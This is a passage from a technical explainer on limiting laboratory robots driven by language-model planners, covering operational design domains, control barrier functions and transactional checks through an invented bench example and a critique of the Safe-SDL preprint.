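# Limiting what laboratory robots can do: operational design domains, control barrier functions and transactional safety protocols

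## Laboratory robots, their hazards and three ways of limiting them

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots carry them out, and the results inform the next choice. Chemists, biologists and materials scientists now run such laboratories. The planner, the software that decides what the robot should do next, is often a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to write text and code. Robots follow the planner's instructions as they move their arms and handle hot vessels and open liquids. A mistake in those instructions can break glass, spill a solvent or overheat a reaction, and at night there may be nobody in the room to notice.

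Engineers therefore want limits on the robot that hold even when the planner is wrong. *Safe-SDL*, a preprint released in February 2026 by researchers at the Shanghai Innovation Institute, Peking University and several other Chinese institutions, proposes combining three such limits. The operational design domain, an idea from self-driving cars, is a written statement of the conditions in which the system may work. The control barrier function, from control theory, lets a filter correct commands in real time when the equipment nears a limit. The transaction, from databases, is a group of steps that the system records as complete only if all of them succeed and sensors confirm them.

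### From a request to a moving part

Some laboratory robots are fixed arms that pass vials and plates between the instruments within their reach. Others are liquid handlers, which measure out small volumes, usually with pipettes that slide along a frame above the bench. Mobile robots are arms on wheeled bases that carry samples between stations and operate standard instruments much as a person would. *PREVENT* (Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) mentions one that ran for eight days with few interruptions. These robots work alongside reactors, ovens, centrifuges and balances, many of which accept commands to set a temperature or stirring speed or to open a valve.

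In AutoDNA, a system that a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built for experiments on DNA and RNA, a request passes through several stages of software before an instrument acts on it. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes six language-model agents that divide the work. A user typed a request for a test that detects a particular genetic sequence, and the planning agent wrote a three-step procedure: mix the reagents, incubate them and read the fluorescence. A coding agent then turned the procedure into a program, using a catalogue of "atomic services", which are single instrument operations described in plain language. A thermal cycler, which holds tubes at set temperatures, has two such services, set_temp and start. The incubation step became commands to cap the tubes, move them to the cycler, set it to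 39 °C and run it for five minutes. Another agent checked which instruments were free and sent them the code. Each instrument's own controller then turns a target temperature into heater current or a target position into motor torque.

The coding agent wrote a working program only when it had the catalogue; otherwise it produced pseudocode that no instrument could run. With the catalogue, it also added the lid-closing step unprompted and noticed that its draft left out a transfer of reagent, an error that would have set the cycler and the fluorescence reader to work on empty wells. It found the error by comparing the program with the descriptions of the instruments. The preprint describes no separate limit on what the instruments may do.

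The agents can also improve recipes. In one series of experiments, they raised the average yield of each step in DNA synthesis from 93 to about 98 percent by changing the washing buffer, adding a surfactant and increasing the concentrations of several ingredients. Nobody had given them a list of variables to try. A planner with that much freedom chooses the chemicals and their amounts as well as the order of work.

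*Nature* published a paper on the system on 4 November 2026. The system's longest demonstration, which wrote data into DNA and read them back, took 11,382 hardware operations, according to 江 (2026) in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*. People still restock the reagents and maintain the machines, as 中村 (2026) points out in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*. The preprint of July 2025 had reported an earlier run of 9,365 operations on 25 instruments in 162.9 hours, or about one operation a minute for nearly a week. No one could assess each command before it ran. Other laboratories work at a similar pace. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected a language model to an automated laboratory that tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in two months, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

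### What can go wrong

The hazards depend partly on the field. For chemistry, *Safe-SDL* lists heat, toxicity and unwanted reactions. Biology adds contamination, the escape of living material and deliberate misuse, while materials laboratories work under extreme conditions. Flash Joule heating, in which a burst of electric current heats a sample, can exceed 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, too quickly for a person to switch it off.

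Veeramani and colleagues observe that mobile robots in chemistry mostly work open-loop, meaning that they carry out a task without checking that it went to plan. A laser scanner keeps the robot from driving into large obstacles, and a force sensor detects unexpected contact with the arm, but both can miss a dropped vial, a contaminated glove or a puddle on the floor. The robot's lithium-ion battery is another hazard, because it can explode in a fire. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix, bake and analyse powders through the night, a jammed rack or a spilled sample halts the work. A graduate student then gets an alert, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed, as Sisson (2026) describes in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, but this works only if the system detects the problem.

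Some failures make the records false without damaging any equipment. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, gradual drift, contamination and sample mix-ups as persistent problems in biological experiments. *Safe-SDL* cites a chemistry case in which a synthesis produced both the intended product and a by-product of identical mass. The mass spectrometer could not tell them apart, so the system treated the synthesis as successful, continued to the next reactions and ended with a complex mixture. Only the science was harmed in this case, but a system that has misidentified the contents of a flask may create a physical hazard by heating the flask or adding something to it.

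It is hard to say how common such accidents are. *Safe-SDL* reports overheated reactions, robot collisions, mistaken reagents and breaches of containment, but gives no places, dates or counts. Its list can help laboratories plan for these kinds of accident, but can't be used to estimate a rate. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), a perspective article that compares these laboratories with self-driving cars, says that possible accidents range from near-misses to catastrophic failures, and argues that safeguards must become a priority as the laboratories take on a wider range of chemistry.

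### A valid command that is not a safe one

A computer can easily check whether a command is well formed, meaning that the instrument exists, the units are right and the number is within the range the software accepts. Whether the command is safe depends largely on conditions it does not describe, such as what the vessel already contains and how fast the cooling works. *Safe-SDL* calls the difference between a well-formed command and a safe one the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap".

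*Safe-SDL* gives the example of a planner that orders all of a catalyst to be added to a reactor at once so that the reaction will finish quickly. The command is valid code, but a simulation predicts that the temperature will shoot up to 300 °C because the reaction would release heat faster than the reactor could remove it. The system rejects the command and prompts the planner to try a slower addition. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which limits how much material can react at once, so the cooling keeps up. The paper presents this as a documented intervention but names no reaction, reactor or laboratory, so it is safer to read it as an illustration than as evidence that the method works.

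Even with better models, part of the gap is likely to remain. The preprint argues that language models learn statistical patterns in text and have no causal grasp of physical processes, and it cites their failures on laboratory safety tests. That seems too sweeping, since AutoDNA's coding agent did work out that the tubes needed lids. A stronger reason is that a planner cannot detect from the text of a request that a cooling pump stopped ten minutes ago, however much chemistry it has learned. A sensor has to register the fault, and some mechanism has to act on it.

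### An invented bench

A small invented example illustrates the point, with round figures to keep the later arithmetic simple. A robot arm carries open 20 mL vials between a rack, a balance with glass doors and a 250 mL jacketed reactor, which is heated or cooled by fluid flowing through its outer shell. At the reactor, the system doses a reagent into a reaction that gives off heat. The reaction runs at 60 °C and must not exceed 100 °C.

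The state of this bench is the list of measured or estimated quantities that describes it at one moment. It includes the position and speed of the arm, whether the balance doors are open, how much liquid each vial holds, the temperatures of the reactor and its jacket, and how much unreacted reagent the reactor contains. Sensors can measure most of these directly, but the software will usually have to estimate the unreacted reagent from the amount dosed and the heat released.

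A command to move an open vial from the rack to the balance is routine when the balance doors are open, but drives the vial into the glass when they are shut. Similarly, an addition that is harmless while coolant flows through the jacket may, if the flow has stopped, heat the reaction by the 40 degrees that separate it from its limit. These accidents also develop at very different speeds. An arm can cover the last few centimetres to the glass in a fraction of a second, a reaction may take minutes to overheat, and a vial with the wrong reagent in it may show no sign of the error until a later step.

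### Three limits in three layers

*Safe-SDL* divides the control of a laboratory into three layers. The planning layer holds the language model, which can run on distant computers because it doesn't have to answer within milliseconds. The orchestration layer turns the plan into operations for particular instruments and tracks what is free and what has already happened. It also contains the Safety Kernel, trusted software that allows or blocks each operation before it starts. At the bottom is the execution layer, where controllers next to the motors and valves must respond within fixed times.

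The framework is mainly a proposal. The preprint, labelled Version 1.0, contains no measured trial of the three methods working together and leaves empirical deployment results to later versions. Its case studies use the framework's terms to interpret existing systems, including UniLabOS, an operating system for laboratories, and Osprey, which requires a person to approve a plan before it reaches the hardware.

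The operational design domain defines the conditions under which the laboratory may operate. For the invented bench, it would state the 100 °C ceiling, how full an open vial may be when the arm carries it, which reagents may be combined in the reactor, and the rule that the balance doors must be open before the arm reaches in. *Safe-SDL* turns each condition into an inequality over the state so that software can test it. People write the domain before the work begins, and the Safety Kernel, in the orchestration layer, checks each proposed operation against it before the operation starts. This check does not protect against later changes, such as a balance door swinging shut while the arm is on its way.

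A control barrier function deals with equipment already in motion. It is a formula whose value is positive while the state is inside a limit and zero at the edge, and some permitted control input must always be able to keep the state from crossing. A safety filter uses it to test commands repeatedly as the equipment runs, many times a second for an arm. The filter passes safe commands unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe command, so that an arm on course for the glass slows and stops short, or a pump doses more gently. *Safe-SDL* is inconsistent about where the filter belongs, since the text places it in the execution layer, on dedicated hardware with verified firmware, but the architecture diagram draws it in the orchestration layer. The placement matters because a crash of the orchestration software may also stop a filter running inside it, while a filter on its own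 hardware can survive.

The transactional protocol governs when a physical operation may begin and when the system may count it as finished. *Safe-SDL* calls it CRUTD, an acronym that has another meaning in UniLabOS. To dose the reactor, the planner submits a request, and the system reserves the equipment and reads the sensors. It then tries the operation in a digital twin, a simulation that sensor data keep in step with the real laboratory, and checks the predicted course against the limits. The command goes to the hardware only if the prediction passes. The sensors must then confirm the result before the system releases the equipment for other work. The orchestration layer manages the whole sequence, which lasts as long as the operation, perhaps seconds for moving a vial and half an hour for a slow addition. If a step fails, the protocol calls for a rollback, which in a database restores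 the old entry exactly. Reagent that has gone into the reactor stays there, so the system needs some further action to make the mixture safe.

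## Writing down the conditions in which the robot may work

Laboratories can borrow a good deal from how road engineers write an operational design domain. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard known as J3016, defines the domain as the operating conditions in which a particular system or feature "is specifically designed to function". One of its examples is a vehicle that works only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. All the conditions must hold at once, so the same vehicle is outside its domain at 20 mph after dark. The current edition dates from April 2021, and a revision of its ISO counterpart began in August 2023, according to the German standards institute DIN's project page, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

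A simple domain makes automation easier. SAE International points out that airport shuttles have run without drivers for decades because they follow a fixed course behind barriers that keep everything else out. That is encouraging for laboratories, since a closed bench is more like the shuttle's track than like a city street. But J3016 defines terms and imposes no requirements, so a manufacturer could describe a domain as it suggests and still build an unsafe vehicle. *Setting AI in context* (2022), a case study in automated driving, adds that the definition does not specify what belongs in a domain or how to argue that the list is complete.

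A second standard, ISO 34503, fills part of that gap. ISO (2023) groups road conditions under scenery (such as junctions, lanes and signs), environmental conditions (such as rain, wind and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). Statements in its format can include something, exclude something or apply only in certain circumstances, and they should have objective boundaries. The standard also separates the design domain from the "target operational domain", the real conditions where someone wants to use the vehicle. ISO notes that in practice no design domain will cover everything in the target. The standard does not set requirements for monitoring the conditions while the vehicle is moving.

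### What a laboratory has to add

The objective boundaries, the rule that every condition must hold at once, and the separation of design from target all carry over directly to a laboratory. If a chemist wants to run a reaction at 95 °C on the hypothetical bench, but the team designed the bench for 90 °C, the request is outside the domain even if the chemistry is sound.

The three groups of conditions carry over less well. The layout of the bench can stand in for scenery, the temperature and ventilation of the room for weather, and people and moving machines for traffic. But none of the groups covers materials, which cause many of the worst accidents. One obvious condition to add is a limit on quantity. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of the technology and its policy implications, observes that most incidents in these laboratories stay small because they handle small amounts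 of reagent. It warns that small quantities may not help in biology, where an escaped organism can multiply. A domain for a biology laboratory therefore needs conditions on containment as well as quantity.

The history of a material matters too. Some ethers, which are common solvents, slowly form explosive peroxides in contact with air, and an old bottle can look just like a fresh one. A laboratory domain therefore needs to include how long a bottle has been open, whereas a road domain can mostly describe present conditions.

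The order of steps also matters. *Safe-SDL* describes a pipette that approaches a vessel along the x-axis, then the y-axis, and then moves down into the liquid. It withdraws in reverse order, rising first. If it moved sideways first, it could hit the vessel wall, even though it would start and finish in the same places. A robot that doses a reactor also changes the conditions that determine whether its next dose is safe, whereas driving leaves the road mostly unchanged.

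Researchers have adapted the operational design domain from road vehicles to ships. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes an "operational envelope" that Rødseth and colleagues proposed for ships and a taxonomy that Nakashima and colleagues developed for autonomous vessels. Neither group simply reused the road categories, and laboratories will probably need their own too.

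### Turning conditions into inequalities

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) treats a vehicle's domain as a subset of all the surroundings it might meet, picked out by statements about their attributes. *Safe-SDL* takes a similar approach to laboratories, but writes each statement as a numerical function of the state:

C = {x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i}

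Here x is the state of the laboratory, each function cᵢ represents one condition and is zero or negative when that condition is met, and C is the set of states that satisfy every condition. For instance, if the reactor temperature T must not exceed 90 °C, the function is c₁(x) = T − 90. At 60 °C its value is −30, which is acceptable. At 93 °C it is 3, and the laboratory is outside its domain even if every other condition holds.

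*Safe-SDL* distinguishes equipment limits such as maximum temperatures and pressures, which it calls the "Safety Boundary", from chemical compatibility requirements, which it calls the "Knowledge Boundary". It also allows for zones that the robot must not enter and steps that must happen in a certain order. A manufacturer can test a reactor and print its maximum temperature on a data sheet, and a thermometer then shows how close the reactor is to that limit. Chemical compatibility, however, depends on which substances are combined. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a review of AI models for chemistry, gives the example of bleach, which it describes as benign alone and hazardous when combined.

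The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of reagents. Ten reagents make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and chemists may never have tested most of them. If the domain lists only the combinations known to be dangerous, the software will accept an untested one. It is safer to list the combinations that chemists have approved and refuse the rest, although this will also rule out some harmless experiments.

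A compatibility rule can still fit the formula. Its function might equal 1 when the reactor holds a combination that nobody has approved, and −1 otherwise. But the value jumps from −1 to 1 as soon as the wrong liquid goes in, so a filter that corrects commands as the equipment nears a boundary can do little to enforce the rule. The software therefore has to check it before the addition starts.

The formula also uses only the present state, so that state has to include anything that matters about the past. In *Safe-SDL*, the state includes inventories of materials and indicators of progress through the procedure. The state of the bench could likewise include the number of days since someone opened a bottle and whether the solvent is already in the reactor. The software can then test the condition "add the solvent first" when the planner requests a dose of reagent.

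### Finding the hazards

The formula is only as good as its list of conditions, which should come from a hazard analysis. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured brainstorming exercise dating from the 1960s. A team goes through the process part by part and combines each quantity with a guide word such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse". For "no flow" in the bench's cooling jacket, the team would identify a failed pump or a kinked hose as possible causes, and a reaction that heats itself as a possible consequence. The team could then set a minimum coolant flow below which dosing stops.

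HAZOP is good for finding what happens when a quantity goes wrong. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is more useful for accidents that happen while every component works as its designers intended. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that STPA is used to find unsafe interactions that arise from software logic, bad timing or mistaken assumptions. A team using STPA asks when each command would be dangerous, looks for what might cause the system to issue it then, and turns the answers into constraints.

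Suppose a balance closes its doors automatically when it starts to weigh. If weighing starts too soon, the doors will close on the robot's arm, even if both machines are working correctly. An STPA team would examine the command "close the doors", notice that it is dangerous while the arm is inside, and forbid it during that time. A rule that only requires the doors to be open before the arm enters would not prevent this.

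There is some evidence that the effort is worthwhile. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that two Google engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service, and that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This was Google's own assessment of a pilot study in software reliability, so it is little guide to how many hazards STPA would find on a chemistry bench. For a bench like this one, it makes sense to use HAZOP for the reactor and STPA for the interactions between the arm, the balance and the planner.

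### A domain for the invented bench

Once the team knows the hazards, it chooses a variable for each and sets a limit with a margin. Suppose the reaction must not exceed 100 °C. If the temperature probe can read 2 °C too low and lag a fast-heating liquid by another 3 °C, the team should subtract at least 5 °C. It subtracts another 5 °C for hot spots where the reagent enters, which gives a limit of 90 °C.

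The arm must keep the vial at least 2 cm from closed glass. At 0.4 metres per second, it travels 1 cm in the 25 milliseconds its controller takes to react. Position errors add half a centimetre, and the team adds another half centimetre as a reserve.

The limit on reagent must account for heat the reactor has not yet released. Suppose each millilitre of unreacted reagent would warm the contents by 2 °C if it reacted without cooling. With r millilitres of unreacted reagent, the temperature could rise to T + 2r, which the team also limits to 90 °C. At the working temperature of 60 °C, the reactor may therefore hold up to 15 mL of unreacted reagent. All the figures in this domain are invented.

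| Condition | Limit | What checks it | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | T ≤ 90 °C | Probe in the liquid | Stop dosing and cool at full power |
| Heat still to come | T + 2r ≤ 90 °C | Probe, with an estimate of r from the dosing record and the heat released | Stop dosing; keep stirring and cooling |
| Coolant flow | At least 2 litres per minute while the reactor holds unreacted reagent | Flow meter | Stop dosing and alert a person |
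| Stirring and order of addition | Solvent in first; stirrer above 200 rpm before and during dosing | Step record and stirrer speed sensor | Stop dosing; leave a stalled stirrer off until a person has checked |
| Reagents that may meet | Approved combinations only | Record of everything added to the reactor | Refuse the addition |
| Gap between vial and closed balance door | At least 2 cm | Sensors in the arm's joints; door switches | Brake the arm |
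| Balance doors | Fully open before the arm enters; no door movement while it is inside | Door switches and arm position | Keep the arm outside, or block the door command |
| Arm speed with an open vial | At most 0.4 m/s | Sensors in the arm's joints | Slow the arm |
| Liquid in an open vial | At most 15 mL in a 20 mL vial | Last weighing | Leave the vial where it stands |
| Contents of the reagent bottle | The reagent named on the label, kept dry since a person filled the bottle | No sensor; the person who filled it signs a record | None automatic, because nothing detects the breach |

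The responses differ because no single action makes every part of the bench safe. Braking suits an arm that is too near the glass, but a reactor that is too hot needs its cooling and stirring to continue. If the stirrer has stalled, reagent may have collected in one part of the vessel, and restarting the stirrer could mix everything at once and release the heat suddenly.

Several of the checks are also weaker than they look. The system estimates the amount of unreacted reagent instead of measuring it, and the estimate will be wrong if the pump delivers more than its record shows. The last weighing gives the amount of liquid in a vial only if nothing has been added since. For each limit, the team should ask what the sensor actually measures and how the reading could be normal when the condition is not met.

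The last row lists the one condition that no sensor on the bench can check. A barcode reader can confirm the label, but the bottle may hold something else, or damp air may have got in weeks ago. Such an error would also undermine other rows, because the figure of 2 °C per millilitre applies only to the right reagent, and the list of approved combinations is useless if the software has the wrong name for a liquid.

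The team can reduce this risk but not remove it. A second person could check the bottle when it is filled, and the system could begin with a trial dose of 2 mL, which should warm the reactor by no more than 4 °C. A larger rise would show that something was wrong, but a smaller one would not prove that the bottle held the right liquid, since the wrong one might react slowly or cause harm without heating.

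### Common faults in a written domain

The table above omits the volume of liquid in the reactor. Suppose the reactor starts with 150 mL of solvent and the planner orders seven doses of 15 mL, waiting each time until the reagent has reacted. Every dose satisfies all ten conditions, but the total reaches 255 mL in a reactor that holds 250 mL. A HAZOP team that applied the guide word "more" to the liquid level would have found the problem, and an eleventh row limiting the contents to 200 mL would solve it.

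Other missing variables are harder to add because the robot cannot sense them. Veeramani and colleagues point out that a robot may try to grasp a rack with a misplaced vial in it and that the error may go unnoticed. A limit on the positions of vials in the rack would have no effect until the team added a camera or another sensor that could detect them.

Limits that each seem reasonable can also allow an unsafe state in combination. For a reaction that normally runs at 60 °C, an earlier draft of the domain might have allowed temperatures up to 90 °C and up to 15 mL of unreacted reagent. A bench at 80 °C with 14 mL unreacted would satisfy both limits but could heat itself to 108 °C. The combined condition, T + 2r ≤ 90, rules this state out. Whenever two quantities contribute to the same accident, the team should consider whether they need a joint limit.

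Vague terms cause trouble because different people or programs can interpret them differently. If the rule is "the doors must be open", a switch that only detects when a door leaves its closed position will report a half-open door as open. The domain should say "fully open", and the switch should be at the far end of the door's travel. Similarly, "move open vials gently" should specify a speed instead of "gently".

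A team can also make the domain so narrow that the work becomes impractical. Suppose it lowered the combined limit from 90 to 64 °C as a precaution. At 60 °C, the reactor could then hold only 2 mL of unreacted reagent, so adding 50 mL would take 25 doses instead of four. If each dose needed 15 minutes to react, the addition would take more than six hours instead of one. An ordinary drift of 4 °C in the reactor temperature would stop dosing altogether. People working under such limits may look for ways to switch them off.

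Carmakers have run into this problem with Level 3 systems, which let drivers take their eyes off the road in certain conditions. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that such systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. They regularly switched themselves off and disappointed customers. BMW is dropping its system from the updated 7 Series this year. The narrow domain gave buyers little reason to pay for the feature, though cost and slow regulation also contributed to the retreat.

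### Permitted states and states that can be kept safe

Even a complete and sensible operational design domain shows only whether the present state is permitted. The equipment may already be moving towards a prohibited state, with no time left to avoid it.

Suppose that the arm is carrying an open vial towards the closed balance door at 0.4 m/s, and the vial is 3 cm from the glass. Every condition in the table holds, including the limits on speed and gap. But the team has limited braking to 2 m/s² to keep the liquid from spilling. Stopping from a speed v with a deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), which here is 4 cm, so the vial will hit the glass. Even if the software checked the table continuously, it would detect no breach until the gap fell below 2 cm, which is too late to stop.

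The remedy is to make the required gap depend on speed. If d is the gap in metres and v is the speed towards the glass in metres per second, the arm can keep its 2 cm distance as long as the following function is zero or greater:

h(x) = d − 0.02 − v²/4

The last term is the braking distance. At 0.4 m/s the vial must be at least 6 cm from the glass, and at 0.2 m/s it can come as close as 3 cm. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form a safe set, which leaves out the permitted states from which the arm can no longer stop in time. The sign convention is the reverse of that for C, where negative values are acceptable.

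The combined limit on the reactor already has this property, in a simplified form. When a millilitre of reagent reacts without cooling, r falls by 1 and T rises by 2, so T + 2r stays the same. Only further dosing or heat from the jacket can increase it, and the system can stop both. A limit on temperature alone does not have this property. At 80 °C with 14 mL unreacted, the reactor is within its 90 °C limit, but if the cooling has failed, it will exceed that limit even if the pump is stopped.

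*Safe-SDL* calls the region in which a system can be kept safe the "Safety Envelope", but defines it too strictly, as the states from which the system is sure to remain within valid operation "under all permissible control actions". Taken literally, this would exclude every position of the arm, since from anywhere on the bench some series of permitted commands would eventually drive it into the glass. The preprint's own equation for a control barrier function requires only that some permitted command can keep the system safe. The safe set therefore depends on what the equipment can do. If worn brakes could slow the arm at only 1 m/s², it would need 8 cm to stop from full speed, and a vial 6 cm from the glass would no longer be in the safe set, even though the written domain had not changed.

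## Keeping a moving arm within its limits with a control barrier function

A control barrier function turns a safe set into a limit on the command sent to the motors at each moment. The modern method comes largely from research on cars. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to adaptive cruise control, in which a car holds the speed its driver has chosen but slows down when it gets close to the vehicle ahead. An arm carrying an open vial towards a closed balance door has much the same problem, but it is easier to solve because the door doesn't move.

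### From a safe set to a limit on the command

The method starts from a model of how the state changes over time:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change, and u is the control input, the command to the motors or pumps. The function f(x) describes changes that happen regardless of the command, such as an arm sagging under its own weight. The function g(x) describes how strongly the command affects each part of the state.

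The simplest model of the arm on the invented bench has one state variable, the distance d in metres between the vial and the closed door. The command u is the arm's speed towards the door, and the model assumes the motors deliver that speed exactly. The distance then changes at the rate ḋ = −u, so f is 0 and g is −1.

Next, the designer chooses a safety function, h(x) = d − 0.05. The safe set, where h(x) ≥ 0, contains every position at least 5 cm from the glass. The written domain requires only 2 cm, so the arm can overshoot the filter's boundary by up to 3 cm without breaching the domain.

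The rate at which h changes follows from the model:

ḣ = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u

The Lie derivative L_f h is the rate at which h would change with no command, and the Lie derivative L_g h is how much each unit of command adds to that rate. For the arm, L_f h is 0 and L_g h is −1, so ḣ = −u. When the arm moves towards the door at 0.3 m/s, its margin shrinks by 0.3 m every second.

The barrier condition limits how quickly that margin may shrink:

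L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

The designer also chooses α, which must be zero when h is zero and must increase with h. Far from the boundary, α(h) is large, so the margin may shrink quickly. The allowed rate of shrinking falls as the arm nears the boundary and is zero at the boundary. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state, at least one permitted command satisfies this condition.

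A common choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant. For the arm, the condition reduces to u ≤ γh. With γ = 2 per second and the vial 25 cm from the door, h is 0.20 m and the arm may approach at up to 0.40 m/s. Much like a driver keeping a safe following distance, the arm must always be at least 1/γ seconds, here half a second, from the boundary at its current speed.

### Why the arm stays in the safe set

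When the vial reaches the boundary, h = 0. Since α(0) is also 0, the condition becomes ḣ ≥ 0, and h cannot fall any further. Nagumo showed in the 1940s that a system stays inside a set with a smooth boundary exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere on that boundary. An arm that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it, a property called forward invariance.

With α(h) = γh, the margin also has a definite lower bound at every later time t:

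h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt)

An arm that starts 25 cm from the door with γ = 2 has at least 2.7 cm of its 20 cm margin left after one second and almost 4 mm after two. The margin can keep shrinking but never reaches zero.

Nagumo's condition applies only at the boundary, so a controller based on it alone could let the arm move quickly towards the door and then require it to stop instantly. Some earlier barrier methods were too restrictive because they required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the safe set, so the arm could never move towards the door, even from the far side of the bench. The function α lets the arm approach but slows it gradually. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, also give a converse result. If some controller can keep the system in a closed and bounded safe set, then h satisfies the barrier condition on that set for some α, so the condition is no stricter than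 necessary.

The theorem requires that the slope of h not vanish on the boundary, a condition that the 2016 paper used in its proof but, as the 2019 survey points out, did not state. The command must also vary continuously with the state, without jumps. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which a filter of this kind meets that requirement. Continuity also helps on the bench, because a command that switches rapidly back and forth would shake the liquid.

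A more serious assumption is that the model is exact. Suppose a badly calibrated motor adds 0.02 m/s towards the door to whatever speed the filter commands. The arm will cross the boundary, but once h is negative, the condition requires h to increase, so the filter commands the arm to back away. With γ = 2, the commanded retreat cancels the motor's error at h = −0.01, and the vial comes to rest 4 cm from the glass instead of 5 cm, which is still within the written domain.

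### Finding the nearest safe command

Many commands may satisfy the barrier condition, including staying still. To interfere as little as possible, the filter picks the one closest to the planner's request, u_AI:

Choose u to minimise ‖u − u_AI‖², subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared distance to minimise and constraints that are linear in u. Computers solve small ones very quickly. Ames and colleagues reported in 2016 that controllers of this type had run at 200 to 1,000 cycles per second on walking robots and scale-model cars. The program can also include motor limits and a separate barrier condition for each obstacle.

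In the one-dimensional example, the answer is the smaller of the requested speed and γh. The quadratic program is more useful when the arm can move in several directions. When the vial is 15 cm from the door, γ = 2 allows 0.2 m/s towards it. If the planner requests 0.3 m/s towards the door and 0.2 m/s sideways, the filter cuts the speed towards the door to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

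*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) compares gradual correction with a cruder filter that switches between the requested command and a safe one. In a test with a real arm and a bag, the unfiltered arm always lifted the bag and spilled its contents. The switching filter kept the bag lowest but let it move very little along the table.

*Safe-SDL* argues that minimal correction preserves the scientific intent of a command. This is true only in a narrow sense, because the program measures the difference between two commands in metres per second, without accounting for the experiment. Slowing an arm by a third may be harmless when it is carrying a sample to the balance, but it may ruin a reaction that needs quenching after exactly ten seconds. The correction can also bend the arm's path, as in the sideways example, so the arm may pass through places the planner never checked.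 Anything it could hit there needs its own barrier.

### How to choose γ

γ determines how hard the arm has to brake. If the planner keeps moving the arm towards the door as fast as the filter allows, the arm's speed is γh. Because h shrinks at that speed, the arm must decelerate at γ × γh, or γ²h. With γ = 2 and the vial 25 cm from the door, this is 0.8 m/s².

The team on the invented bench lets the filter brake at up to 1 m/s², half of what the open liquid can tolerate, and keeps the rest in reserve for emergency stops. A γ of 2 works within this limit. With γ = 10, the condition allows the arm to approach at 2.0 m/s from the same position, and continuing to satisfy the condition would take 20 m/s² of braking. At 1 m/s², the arm would need two metres to stop.

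| γ (per second) | Speed allowed at 25 cm | Braking needed at that speed | Where an arm moving at 0.4 m/s starts to slow | Braking needed from 0.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 m/s | 0.05 m/s² | 85 cm from the door | 0.2 m/s² |
| 2 | 0.40 m/s | 0.8 m/s² | 25 cm | 0.8 m/s² |
| 10 | 2.0 m/s | 20 m/s² | 9 cm | 4 m/s² |

Even with the domain's speed limit of 0.4 m/s, γ = 10 is too high. The filter would let the arm travel at full speed until the vial was 9 cm from the glass, and would then require 4 m/s² of braking. The arm can brake at only 1 m/s², so it would take 8 cm to stop and end up 1 cm from the glass, which breaches the written domain. The hardest braking required is γ times the top speed, so γ can be at most 2.5 on this bench.

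A very small γ is safe if the motor is accurate, but it makes the arm slow. With γ = 0.5, the arm would have to start slowing 85 cm from the door, which may be most of the length of the bench. The overshoot in the example of the badly calibrated motor equals the speed error divided by γ, so it would also grow from 1 cm to 4 cm and take the arm outside its domain.

*Safe-SDL* describes the effect of γ differently. The preprint states that a higher γ gives faster responses but may need larger corrections, while a lower γ gives smoother responses. For the arm, however, a higher γ makes the filter respond later. When the vial is 15 cm from the door and the planner requests 0.4 m/s, a filter with γ = 2 halves the speed, whereas one with γ = 10 does nothing. The filter with γ = 10 makes its large correction later, when the arm has less room to slow down. The preprint's description fits better once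 the arm is outside the safe set, where a higher γ brings it back faster.

*Safe-SDL* also claims that α(h) = γh "ensures exponential convergence toward the safe boundary", which is misleading. This choice of α sets an exponential limit on how fast the arm may approach the boundary, but doesn't make the arm approach it. An arm whose task doesn't take it near the door can stay on the other side of the bench. The paper is right, though, that engineers should match γ to what the motors can deliver.

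Different obstacles may need different choices of α. *Safe-SDL* writes the same α for all of them, but Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set one for each in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*. In a demonstration where their robot carried a cup of water near some books, they replaced α(h) = h² with h²/4 to make it approach the books more cautiously. A laboratory could do the same for an arm that carries a full vial past an expensive instrument.

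### When the command is a force

So far the command has been a speed. Many arms instead take a torque, or turning force, command for each joint. Torque changes the joint's speed first and its position only later, so the basic method no longer works.

In the simplest model of such an arm, the state includes the distance d to the door and the speed v towards it, and the command u is the acceleration towards the door. With h = d − 0.05, the rate of change is ḣ = −v, which does not contain u, so L_g h is zero. The barrier condition becomes −v ≥ −γh. In any given state, either every command satisfies this condition or none does, so the filter cannot use it to separate safe commands from unsafe ones.

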